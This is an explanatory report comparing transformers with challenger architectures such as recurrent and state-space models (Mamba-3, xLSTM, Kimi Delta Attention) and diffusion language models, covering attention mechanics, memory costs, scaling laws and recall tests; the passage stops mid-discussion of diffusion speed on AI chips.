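# Present-day AI approaches that trail transformers but might overtake them

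## What transformers are and what it would mean to overtake them

A transformer is a kind of neural network that handles text, images or other data as a sequence of small units and lets each unit use information from the others. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper on machine translation. It is now the standard basis of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In late 2025, the machine-learning author Raschka still described the largest and most capable open-weight models (those whose learned numbers anyone can download) as transformers in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, and put GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 in the same class.

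Four groups of alternatives to the transformer have serious backers. Recurrent and state-space models keep a compact memory of the text they have read. Diffusion language models fill in many words at once. Some agents plan with a world model, a learned predictor of how their surroundings will change. Neurosymbolic systems join a neural network to explicit rules, programs, search or a proof checker. Whether any of these could overtake the transformer depends a good deal on what "overtake" means. Defining it requires a rough understanding of how a transformer works and how researchers measure performance.

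### How a transformer produces text

Before a language model processes a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a second block transforms each token's vector separately. In most large models, that second block is now a "mixture of experts", a big collection of sub-networks, only a few of which run for each token.

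Attention is the part that the challengers argue about. For every token the layer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a file, and the value like the file's contents. To update one token, the layer multiplies that token's query with the key of every token it may see, which gives a score for each. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer then takes the weighted sum of the values. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two thirds of the result comes from the first token. With the vectors stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key vector. (Dividing by √d just keeps the scores in a workable range.)

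Nearly all chatbots are autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. A mask hides later tokens, so information flows only forwards. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 runs, and no run can start until the previous one has finished.

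A transformer compares every token with every other, so a text of n tokens produces a table of n × n scores, and doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could take in 2,048 tokens, or about 4 million pairs. Many current models accept a million tokens, or a trillion pairs, which is roughly 490 times the length and 240,000 times the comparisons. (The mask halves both pair counts, so their ratio stays the same.) The problem is worse for images. Gwern, an essayist who keeps a long bibliography of attempts to fix it, points out that a single image 256 pixels square is already a sequence of 65,536 units. On short texts the quadratic term hardly matters, because most of the compute goes to the rest of the network, where the work grows only in proportion to length.

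Attention also takes up memory, because the program stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a "KV cache" to avoid recomputing them at every step. For a standard attention layer, Raschka gives the cache's size as the number of texts in the batch × tokens × attention heads × numbers per head × 2 × bytes per number, where a "head" is one of several copies of attention that run side by side and the 2 covers keys and values. In a hypothetical but typical network with 48 layers, 32 heads of 128 numbers each and two bytes per number, each token occupies about 0.8 megabytes. A thousand tokens fit easily in memory, but for a single user, a million tokens need nearly 800 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

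In practice, transformers need less compute and memory than that, because designers have spent years reducing both. Some designs share keys and values between heads, or compress them. Others limit how far back most layers can attend. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes Arcee AI's Trinity Large, in which three of every four attention layers reach back only 4,096 tokens. A challenger therefore has to beat current transformers, which is much harder than beating the 2017 version. In mid-2023, after listing dozens of proposals, Gwern concluded that none had displaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches.

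### Loss, compute and scaling laws

Developers train a language model by showing it text and adjusting its numbers so that it predicts the next token better. They usually score it by its loss, which is its prediction error on text held out from training. The loss on a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 0.69 if the model gave that token 50% and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. Researchers average this over a large sample, and lower is better.

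Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter (one adjustable number in the network) per training token. By that rule, training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, data or model size grows. The fits are often smooth enough for a laboratory to predict the results of a large training run from small ones. They also allow a fair comparison between methods. If a new method reaches the same loss as the old one with a quarter of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 4. A gain below 1 means the new method needs more compute than the old one to reach the same loss.

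Here is an invented example, in which the transformer's loss falls by 0.3 with every tenfold increase in compute and a challenger's falls by 0.4. (Real curves flatten out towards a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly.)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's loss | Challenger's loss | Challenger's compute-equivalent gain at that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 10²¹ | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
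| 10²² | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 10²³ | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

At 10²⁰ FLOP the challenger needs nearly five times as much compute as a transformer for the same result, and a laboratory with a budget of 10²¹ FLOP would probably drop it. But the curves meet at 10²² FLOP, the crossover, and beyond that the challenger leads by a growing margin. In the first two rows the challenger has hidden rising returns, meaning that its present results are worse than the leader's but it gains more from each extra unit of compute. The same can hold for research effort in place of compute. Most improvements that laboratories report probably give a roughly constant gain, which shifts the whole curve down without changing its slope. A method that trails by a constant factor never catches up, however large the run, and one small experiment cannot distinguish it from a method with hidden rising returns.

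Real figures rarely isolate the effect of a single change. *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's announcement of its largest model, reports an improvement in "scaling efficiency" of about 2.5 times over its predecessor, Kimi K2, a measure similar to compute-equivalent gain. But this figure is the combined effect of changes to the attention mechanism, the connections between layers, the mixture of experts, the data and the training recipe.

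### Three senses of "overtake"

In the narrowest sense, overtaking transformers means replacing attention inside the network. A recurrent model summarizes the text so far in a fixed-size memory that it updates with each token, so total compute grows in proportion to length and the memory does not grow. By Raschka's formulas, with heads 128 numbers wide, that memory is only as large as the KV cache of 64 tokens. Squeezing a whole book into it loses detail, and the best-known recent designs keep some attention layers alongside the recurrent ones. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that such a mixture beat full attention in matched comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. According to Raschka, it uses 75% less KV cache than full attention and generates text up to six times as fast. These models still predict the next token and write from left to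 right, as transformers do.

A network like that may or may not count as a transformer. Raschka describes Kimi Linear as a transformer with state-space components and some similar networks as state-space models with transformer components, but concedes that they could all be grouped in one category. Any argument over whether this kind of overtaking has happened is therefore partly about labels.

Diffusion language models keep the network mostly unchanged but replace left-to-right generation. They start with masked or noisy text and fill in many positions at once over several passes. Raschka estimates that 64 such passes are still more efficient than the 2,000 sequential steps an autoregressive model needs for a 2,000-token answer. The network is usually a transformer without the mask that prevents each token from attending to later ones. This is true of the commercial Mercury models, according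 to the technical report *Mercury* (2025), and of DiffusionGemma, which Google built on the same backbone as its ordinary Gemma 4. Diffusion could therefore replace autoregressive generation without replacing the transformer.

World models and neurosymbolic systems would make a larger change by replacing the language model as the core of the system. An agent with a world model can use a predictor to simulate possible actions and choose the one with the best predicted result. In a neurosymbolic system, a network can propose steps in a proof while a checker accepts or rejects each one. A transformer may well still serve as the predictor or propose the steps, but these approaches change which part of the system makes the decisions and what developers train it to do.

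A challenger can win in one of these senses and make no difference in another. For example, a diffusion model could use recurrent layers, and a world model could be a plain transformer trained on video.

Which approach comes out ahead can also depend on what is measured. DiffusionGemma runs up to four times faster than standard generation on graphics chips, but Google's launch post, *DiffusionGemma*, rates its output quality below that of ordinary Gemma 4 and recommends the ordinary model wherever quality comes first. Diffusion might therefore reasonably be called the winner for quick document edits, but not for hard problems. Celeris-1, a commercial model, is a more extreme case. *Celeris*, a page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists its speed as 1,521 tokens per second and its score as 6 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines tests in areas such as coding,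 science and office work. The leading models scored 53 on a near-identical version of the index.

An efficient attention mechanism does not guarantee a low cost per answer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and a mid-effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol both score 46 in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. The leaderboard lists Kimi at $3.68 per task and 32 tokens a second, and the OpenAI model at $0.36 per task and 53 tokens a second. Prices include profit margins, and Kimi is a very large network, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

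Because the supply of good text is finite, a method that learned more from each token could also overtake transformers, even if it used more compute. But for forecasts of how capable AI will become, the most important measures are loss per unit of compute in the largest training runs and the best ability available at any price. Speed and cost affect these indirectly, since a model that is cheaper to run can reason for longer on each problem within the same budget.

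### The standing of the leading models in December 2026

The strongest public models at the start of December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index in November, and found that Google's newest release, Gemini 4 Neon, was slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

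Most observers think all of these are transformers, and they are probably right, but the public evidence is thin because the companies keep most of the design secret. For example, Google did not disclose Gemini 3 Pro's parameter count or the details of its architecture. DeepLearning.AI's article *Gemini Takes the Lead* lists the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a mixture-of-experts transformer, but readers can learn little from that label about what the attention layers contain. As Raschka uses the term, a network could still be called a transformer even if three quarters of its attention were replaced. Recurrent layers may therefore have already replaced most of the attention in some leading closed model without anyone outside the company knowing.

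Among models with a published design, the best-placed challenger is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 4 November 2026. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 93 layers in its text network, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent-style mechanism from Kimi Linear. The other 24 use sparse attention, in which each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions, chosen by a learned index. None of the 93 layers performs the full all-pairs attention of the 2017 design.

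Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top American models but led the other open-weight models in an Artificial Analysis leaderboard snapshot that predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 46, behind nine models from four American companies, including Gemini 4 Carbon (59), Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and GPT-6 Astra (57). The next open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, ranked higher in July, when Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it third in the world, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot acknowledged the same order in its own announcement.

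I would be wrong to read either gap as a test of attention against recurrence.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, five times as many as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and its size could account for much of its lead over other open models. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 341 on a second scale, a statistical estimate of general ability, and gives Tencent's much smaller Hy4 327. The American companies' lead may likewise come from more compute, better data or more training after the initial run. The leaderboard compares language models, so it does not rank world models or neurosymbolic systems as classes.

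### Takeoff speed and returns to research

A successor to transformers matters partly because it could change forecasts of AI progress. Takeoff speed, which is how fast AI capability grows once AI does most AI research, depends heavily on the returns to that research. Forecasters often express these returns as a parameter, r, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If returns are high, better AI produces better research, which improves AI even faster, while low returns make each improvement smaller than the last and slow progress unless more chips arrive. An estimate of r drawn from the history of transformers would be too low if they were overtaken by an approach with rising returns that had gone unnoticed.

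## The case for recurrent and state-space models

Recurrent networks were the standard tool for modelling text before transformers replaced them. The best-known kind, the long short-term memory (LSTM), dates from a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Hochreiter now works on a modernised version, xLSTM, at the University of Linz and the Austrian company NXAI. Albert Gu and Tri Dao developed a similar design, Mamba, from state-space models, the equations engineers use for systems whose internal state changes over time.

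Their shared argument is that recurrent models need less compute to handle long sequences. A chatbot that reasons at length may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and a coding agent may read far more. In a transformer, each new token takes more compute than the last, whereas in a recurrent model the hundred-thousandth token takes the same amount as the first. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mamba-3*, which presents the latest design from Gu and Dao's groups, that running models takes up a growing share of all AI compute, so designers should start from the compute needed to generate text.

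### What a fixed-size memory saves

A transformer with 48 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128 in each layer, and two bytes per number adds 48 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes, or about 0.2 megabytes, to the KV cache for every token. The earlier figure of 0.8 megabytes was for heads that do not share keys and values, whereas here groups of four share them. Even with this sharing, a million tokens need about 197 gigabytes, more than two H100 chips can hold.

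If every attention layer were replaced with a recurrent layer of 32 heads, each with a memory of 128 × 128 numbers, these memories would take up 48 × 32 × 128 × 128 × 2 bytes, about 50 megabytes, however long the text gets. The transformer's cache is smaller than this up to about 256 tokens, but nearly 4,000 times as large at a million tokens.

The size of the cache affects speed as well as storage. To generate one token, the chip has to read the whole cache, so at a million tokens of context the transformer moves 197 gigabytes for each new token. The recurrent network reads and rewrites 50 megabytes. Serving many users at once doesn't help much, because they can share one copy of the model's parameters but each needs a separate cache.

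Better transformer designs narrow the memory gap. Multi-head latent attention, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compresses the transformer's cache. By the formula in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), the compressed cache in this example takes about 55 gigabytes for a million tokens, which is still some 1,100 times the recurrent memory. Developers can try to compress the recurrent memory too, but this is risky. *When Dynamic Scaling Fails* (2026) reports that storing it in 4-bit numbers and rescaling them at every token increased the memory's overall magnitude by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. The damaged model could still retrieve a planted fact, which is the usual check, but it no longer worked as a language model.

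### How the memory works

A modern recurrent layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, just as attention does. The simplest recurrent layer, linear attention, drops the softmax, and this allows it to multiply in a different order. It need not compare the query with every key and then add up the values, which is (QKᵀ)V. It can combine the keys with the values first, as Q(KᵀV). The product KᵀV is a table of fixed size, and the layer can build it one token at a time:

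S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

Here S_t is the memory after token t, and k_t v_tᵀ is the table of products of every number in the key with every number in the value. The layer reads the memory by computing S_tᵀq_t, which is the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query.

Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one. The layer stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0), so the memory becomes (3, 0), and a query of (1, 0) returns 3. If the text later gives a new value, 5, for the same key, the memory becomes (8, 0) and the query returns 8 instead of 5. In long texts, keys also start to overlap, so a query for one returns a mixture that includes the values of others.

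Forgetting helps with the crowding. Before it adds the new token, the layer multiplies the old memory by a number α_t between 0 and 1:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

With α fixed at 0.99, an entry keeps 37% of its strength after 100 tokens, while at 0.9 it keeps almost none. Mamba and its relatives compute α from the current token, so they can learn, for example, to hold their memory through filler words and clear it when a new document starts. In Mamba-2, the network computes a step size for each token, and a larger step size both erases more of the old memory and writes the new token more strongly.

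In *2Mamba2Furious*, Mongaras and Larson (2026) measured how much each component of Mamba-2 contributes by adding the components one at a time to plain linear attention in a model of about 300 million parameters. Forgetting helped most, and its best form cut the loss from 3.13 to 2.88. A short convolution, which blends each token with the one before it, brought the loss to 2.93. The other components had much smaller effects.

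To replace an old association cleanly, a layer can use the delta rule. It looks up what the memory currently returns for the new key and writes only the difference between that and the new value:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t k_t (v_t − S_{t−1}ᵀk_t)ᵀ

In the example, the memory returns 3 and the new value is 5. With β = 1, the layer adds 2, and the query then returns 5. With β = 0.5, it would return 4. Entries under unrelated keys (those at right angles to this one) stay the same. Developers train networks by gradient descent, and the formula is also one step of that method, applied to the error between the value the memory returns and the value it should return. So the layer in effect trains a tiny model of the text while processing it. Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with forgetting. Kimi Delta Attention, the mechanism in Kimi K3, also gives each channel of the memory its own forgetting rate.

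### Training without going token by token

LSTMs lost to transformers largely because they were slow to train. Each step needed the memory from the step before, so an 8,192-token text took 8,192 steps in a row and left most of the chip idle. The updates above avoid this because they are linear in the memory: they only multiply it and add to it. Two such updates can be merged into one. Multiplying by a₁ and adding b₁, then multiplying by a₂ and adding b₂, is the same as multiplying by a₂a₁ and adding a₂b₁ + b₂. A chip can therefore merge the updates for all neighbouring pairs of tokens at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, getting through 8,192 tokens in 13 rounds.

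Developers usually prefer a compromise that suits the matrix hardware on AI chips. They cut the text into chunks, which are 64 tokens long in the xLSTM work. Inside a chunk, the layer compares all pairs of tokens, much as attention does, which takes little compute because the chunk is short. Between chunks, it passes on only the memory. The number of chunks, and so the total work, grows in proportion to the length of the text. When the trained model writes text, the same layer switches to the one-token update.

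### What Mamba-3 changes

At each step, Mamba-2 adds only the current token's contribution to the memory, while Mamba-3 adds a weighted mixture of the current and previous contributions, with weights that depend on the token. The idea comes from the trapezoidal rule for estimating the area under a curve, which uses both ends of each interval instead of just one. Together with some small learned constants, this change made the short convolution unnecessary.

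Lahoti and colleagues also let the memory rotate. In Mamba-2, multiplying by α can only shrink the stored values, which makes it hard for the model to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A rotating memory can turn half a circle at each 1 and stay still at each 0, so its final direction shows whether the count is odd. Mamba-3 scored 100% on this task and Mamba-2 scored 0.9%, on a scale where guessing scores near zero.

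The remaining change uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. When a recurrent model writes a token, the chip spends most of its time fetching the memory. It performs about 2.5 operations per byte fetched, while an H100 could perform about 295. The MIMO (multi-input, multi-output) variant of Mamba-3 uses some of this spare capacity to write four keys and values into the memory at each step instead of one. A step of the MIMO layer took 0.179 milliseconds, compared with 0.156 for plain Mamba-3 and 0.203 for Mamba-2. In training, the MIMO layer's core computation takes about twice as long as the plain version's.

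The team trained each design at four sizes, using the same procedure and the same 100 billion tokens of web text. The table gives perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better), followed by average accuracy on seven standard language tests.

| Parameters | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba-3 | Mamba-3 MIMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 16.89 / 42.8% | 16.76 / 42.9% | 16.52 / 43.2% | 16.59 / 43.4% | 16.46 / 43.5% |
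| 440 million | 13.03 / 49.6% | 13.00 / 49.6% | 13.01 / 49.7% | 12.87 / 49.8% | 12.72 / 51.0% |
| 880 million | 11.42 / 52.8% | 11.35 / 53.4% | 11.37 / 53.7% | 11.23 / 54.4% | 11.11 / 55.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 10.51 / 55.4% | 10.47 / 55.7% | 10.45 / 55.8% | 10.35 / 56.4% | 10.24 / 57.6% |

Both versions of Mamba-3 beat the transformer at every size, but not by much. The MIMO version's loss was 0.026 lower at both 180 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though its lead in accuracy grew from 0.7 points at the smaller size to 2.2 at the larger. The training texts were only 2,048 tokens long, so the comparison shows that Mamba-3 is competitive at lengths where attention still takes little compute.

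The gap in speed is much larger. In a benchmark against Llama-3.2-1B, a small transformer running on optimised software, both models took about the same time to read a prompt and write a reply at 512 tokens. At 16,384 tokens, the transformer took seven times as long as the other model. The extra time all came from writing the reply, since the transformer read the prompt about 25% faster.

### The xLSTM scaling study

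Beck and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of training compute, with 292 transformer runs and 380 xLSTM runs. Model sizes ranged from 80 million to 7 billion parameters, training sets from 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and compute budgets from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The team trained both designs on the same filtered web text, mostly in sequences of 8,192 tokens. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every budget tested.

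In one set of runs, the team fixed the model size and increased the data from 22 tokens per parameter, which is about the ratio that makes the best use of training compute, to as many as 2,200. Developers often go well past that ratio because a small model trained on a lot of data takes little compute to run. Like transformers, xLSTM kept improving at a steady rate as the data increased. In the other set, the team fixed the training compute and varied the split between model size and data. The best xLSTM for a given amount of compute was larger than the best transformer.

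That difference in size probably explains the lower loss. When loss is plotted against size, the best models of both designs fall close to a single line, so at a given size a recurrent layer seems to give about as good a model as an attention layer. But the recurrent layer takes less compute to train, so the same amount of compute can train a model with more parameters. How much compute it saves depends on the length of the text. As training sequences grew from 2,048 to 8,192 and then 16,384 tokens, the best transformer for a given amount of compute got markedly smaller, while the best xLSTM hardly changed in size.

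xLSTM was faster to run as well. With prompts of about 16,000 tokens, it produced its first token in 30–50% less time than a transformer of the same size. After that, the largest xLSTM wrote each token faster than the smallest transformer.

It is harder to say how much of this advantage would remain against a current transformer. The baseline is a dense Llama-2 design from 2023, with full attention in every layer. If xLSTM wins because attention takes so much compute, it should win by less against models like Trinity Large, where most attention layers cover only the last 4,096 tokens (though at 8,192 tokens that limit would save only a little). A mixture of experts might increase xLSTM's advantage, because it reduces the compute used by the rest of the network and so makes attention a larger share of the total. Beck and colleagues tested neither design, and they list mixtures of experts and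 hybrids as future work.

An independent replication would also be useful, because three of the five authors, including Hochreiter, are affiliated with NXAI, which develops xLSTM, and both designs used a training recipe that the team had adapted from an earlier xLSTM model. They don't seem to have trained the transformer badly, though. They found that its best size grows as compute to the power 0.575, which is close to the 0.571 that an independent group had found.

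Beck and colleagues' results give no evidence that xLSTM's lead over the transformer grows with compute, which matters more for a forecast than the lead itself. They fitted loss as a power of compute, and the transformer's exponent was slightly higher at all five ratios of data to model size where they reported both. At 22 tokens per parameter, it was 0.050, against 0.047 for xLSTM. Taken literally, these exponents mean that the transformer's loss improves by about 0.7% relative to xLSTM's with every tenfold increase in compute, though the difference may well be noise.

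The study measured only loss and did not test what the models can do. A model could be poor at exact recall with barely any effect on its average loss over all tokens.

### Exact recall

If a contract gives an account number on page 3 and a model needs it on page 90, a transformer can attend directly to the original digits, while a recurrent model has only what remains in its memory. Researchers call the ability to retrieve an earlier item from a partial cue "associative recall".

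Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured the gap on ordinary text. They trained models of about 340 million parameters with four recurrent designs and with standard attention, then picked out word pairs that are rare in general but had already occurred earlier in the same passage. A model could predict the second word of such a pair by looking back. These second words made up 1.7% of the text. On them, the recurrent models had 0.12 to 0.22 more loss than the transformer, while on everything else they were about level. The gap was widest, at 0.52 to 0.85, for a rare word that had first appeared at least 512 tokens earlier, after the same preceding token. Because so few tokens are affected, the deficit adds less than 0.004 to average loss, and a comparison like the xLSTM study would hardly show it.

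Mamba-3 trails transformers at pulling facts out of documents. On two tests of this ability, the 1.5-billion-parameter transformer in the Mamba-3 comparison scored 48.9% and 58.4%. Plain Mamba-3 scored 28.5% and 23.4%, and the MIMO version scored 36.3% and 29.3%. On TriviaQA, where a question comes with a supporting text, the difference was only a few points.

Lindqvist and Orvieto think training is more to blame than memory size. They trained single layers only on recall and found that the number of pairs a layer can retrieve grows in proportion to its memory, at about one pair for every 32 to 36 numbers stored. This ratio predicts roughly 3,600 pairs for a layer from their language models. When they gave a DeltaNet layer of that size 4,096 pairs, it retrieved 3,442. If the same ratio held for the 48-layer network above, each layer could retain about 14,600 pairs.

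Ordinary training leaves most of this capacity unused. When asked to repeat a 2,048-token passage, with the correct preceding text supplied at each step, the transformer predicted 95.4% of the tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did hardly better than it would have without seeing the passage. After training specifically on copying, it reached 99.8%, but it became a much worse language model, and its accuracy on text it had not seen before fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

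A gentler method worked better. The researchers repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave extra weight to tokens that are easier to predict with distant context. Doing this in the last fifth of training raised the recurrent models' average score on document extraction by 18.5 points but worsened perplexity by about 2 points. A Kimi Delta Attention model trained this way throughout scored 48.9%, close to the 52.1% of a transformer with standard training. Transformers also improve with this method, however, so they remain ahead. The recurrent model also still made mistakes when it had to produce a complete answer unaided. On tests that hide a number or phrase in a long text, its score rose from 37% to only 54%.

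Another remedy is a bigger memory. In 2Mamba, Mongaras and Larson square the match between query and key, which expands each head's memory from d × d numbers to roughly d² × d. They report that this nearly closes the gap in loss with standard attention. But with heads 128 numbers wide, the memory is as large as the KV cache of about 8,000 tokens before any savings, so it takes less space than the cache only on longer texts. No fixed size would be enough for every text, as theorists have proved for copying.

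### Bringing back nonlinear updates

Linear updates also restrict what a layer can compute as it processes a sequence, and a larger memory doesn't fix this. Some researchers therefore want to bring back the older, nonlinear recurrences, but nonlinear updates can't be merged in pairs the way linear ones can.

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), a project at Apple, gets round this with Newton's method. It starts with a guess for the memory at every position in the text at once, replaces the nonlinear update with a linear approximation around that guess, and solves the linear version by merging pairs. The solution becomes the next guess. Three rounds were enough in all the paper's tests, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than processing one token at a time.

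This allowed the Apple team to train an LSTM and a simpler relative called the GRU, with 7 billion parameters each. They had to simplify both so that each number in the memory updates independently of the others. The LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16 and the GRU 9.19, better than a transformer's 9.55 but worse than Mamba-2's 8.62. Results on other tests were more mixed. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, the LSTM scored 57.7% and the transformer 61.5%.

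*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) introduces Supervised Memory Training, in which the recurrent network does not run along the text during the main phase of training. Instead, a transformer reads the text so far and compresses it into a memory of fixed size. A separate decoder predicts the following text from that memory, which trains the transformer to keep what is useful for prediction and drop the rest. The recurrent network then has the much easier task of learning to produce the transformer's memory at the next point, given the memory at the current point and the next token. Each position is a separate example, so a chip can process them all in parallel. The error signal also travels a short path, whereas in standard training it passes back through every step and tends to fade or explode.

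Once the recurrent network runs on its own memories, small errors accumulate. A step-by-step fine-tuning phase corrects this, so the method reduces sequential training but doesn't eliminate it. The experiments were also small, using simple children's stories, one character at a time, and drawings and handwritten digits, one pixel at a time. The main runs were capped at a day on one chip. In most of these experiments, the method needed fewer sequential operations than standard training to reach a given loss. Larger networks also imitated the transformer more closely, which is encouraging. But the method failed on one synthetic task, associative recall, and the main comparisons left out Mamba and standard transformers, so it is unknown whether such networks could compete with either.

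### Keeping some attention

The simplest answer to the recall problem is to keep a few attention layers. When Lahoti and colleagues put one attention layer after every five Mamba-3 layers, the scores on the two extraction tests rose to 58.5% and 65.9%, above the pure transformer's. The researchers predict that developers will use recurrent layers mostly in hybrids like this. Kimi Linear and its successors are already hybrids, although the Chinese developer MiniMax went back to full attention after trying a hybrid.

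A hybrid gives up part of the memory savings of recurrence. With eight attention layers out of 48, the network in the memory example would need about 33 gigabytes for a million tokens. That is a sixth of the transformer's cache, but more than 600 times the 50 megabytes of the purely recurrent version, and it grows with every token.

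## The case for diffusion language models

Unlike recurrent models, diffusion language models do not write one token after another. The idea comes from image generators, which start with random noise and turn all of it into a picture over several passes. In text, the noise is usually a mask that hides a token, and the network learns to predict the hidden tokens.

The commercial argument for diffusion is speed, because a chip can fill in many blanks in a text at once. Stefano Ermon, who runs Inception, and his co-founder Volodymyr Kuleshov, of Cornell, are pursuing this speed with the company's Mercury models. Several academic groups also favour diffusion, but for a different reason. They think a network trained to fill in blanks learns more from a limited supply of text, which would matter a lot if developers ran out of new text before they ran out of chips.

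### Learning to fill in blanks

Take the sentence "She flew to New York" and treat each word as a token. During training, a program picks a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1, then hides each word with that probability. Suppose r is 0.4 and the program hides two words:

She □ to New □

The network takes the whole line as input, including the words to the right of a blank, and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary at each blank. If it assigns 20% to "flew" and 80% to "York", the losses are 1.61 and 0.22, which add up to 1.83. The program divides this sum by r, which gives 4.58, or 0.92 for each of the five words. This makes up for the words that stayed visible, since a lightly masked text has few blanks to score and would otherwise add little to the total loss.

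Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, write the training loss as the average, over random values of r and random masks, of

(1/r) × Σ −log p(xᵢ | x̃)

where x̃ is the partly masked text and the sum runs over the hidden tokens xᵢ. This average is an upper limit on the model's true loss, which makes comparisons with autoregressive models awkward.

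The next time the same sentence comes up, the program picks a new r and hides different words. An autoregressive model trains on the same five predictions every time, each based on the words to the left. A diffusion model can train on 2⁵ = 32 versions of the sentence, one of which hides nothing. This variety is the basis for the claim that diffusion models make better use of scarce data, but it also slows learning. On average, half the words are visible and contribute nothing to the loss, and the network has to learn to predict words in any order, while an autoregressive model can specialise in one.

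### Writing in several passes

To answer the question "Where did Ana go?" in five words, the model starts with five blanks. On the first pass, the network gives probabilities for all five positions, and the program keeps the most probable words, perhaps "She" and "to". The second pass starts from "She □ to □ □" and adds "flew" and "New". The third adds "York", so the model has written five words in three passes.

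Filling more blanks per pass saves time but causes mistakes. Suppose New York and Los Angeles are equally likely, so the network gives "New" and "Los" 50% each for the fourth word, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each for the fifth. If the program draws both words in the same pass, it draws them independently, and half the time the result is "New Angeles" or "Los York". Drawing the fourth word first avoids this, because the network then uses it to predict the fifth on the next pass.

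In plain masked diffusion, a token stays fixed once the model has revealed it, so an error such as "New Angeles" would be permanent (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*). Error correction, which advocates often mention as a strength of diffusion, therefore requires an extra mechanism. ByteDance's Seed Diffusion, for example, lets the model edit visible tokens to fix its own mistakes, according to *Building diffusionGPT*, a programmer's account of copying the method. The research aims of IESL, a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, include revising earlier decisions and filling gaps of any length in existing text.

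### Block diffusion

A model that masks a whole text at once has to fix the length of its answer in advance. It also can't reuse a KV cache, because filling in a late blank can change the vectors of every earlier token.

Block diffusion solves both problems. The model generates text one block at a time, filling in the blanks within each block in any order. Finished blocks don't change, so the program can cache their keys and values. The model can also keep adding blocks for as long as it needs. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all large diffusion language models now work this way, usually with blocks of 4 to 32 tokens. With blocks of one token, the model would be autoregressive.

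Training takes more compute, because the network needs a clean copy of the earlier text as well as the masked block. The simplest method runs both through the same layers, which roughly doubles the compute for each training step. A newer encoder-decoder design uses less compute by sending the clean text through one stack of layers and the masked block through a second stack, which can use the first stack's results.

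### Why parallel writing suits AI chips

The speed argument starts from the same idle capacity that Mamba-3's MIMO variant uses. An H100 can perform roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes and is used in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the number of operations per byte roughly equals the number of tokens the chip processes at once.

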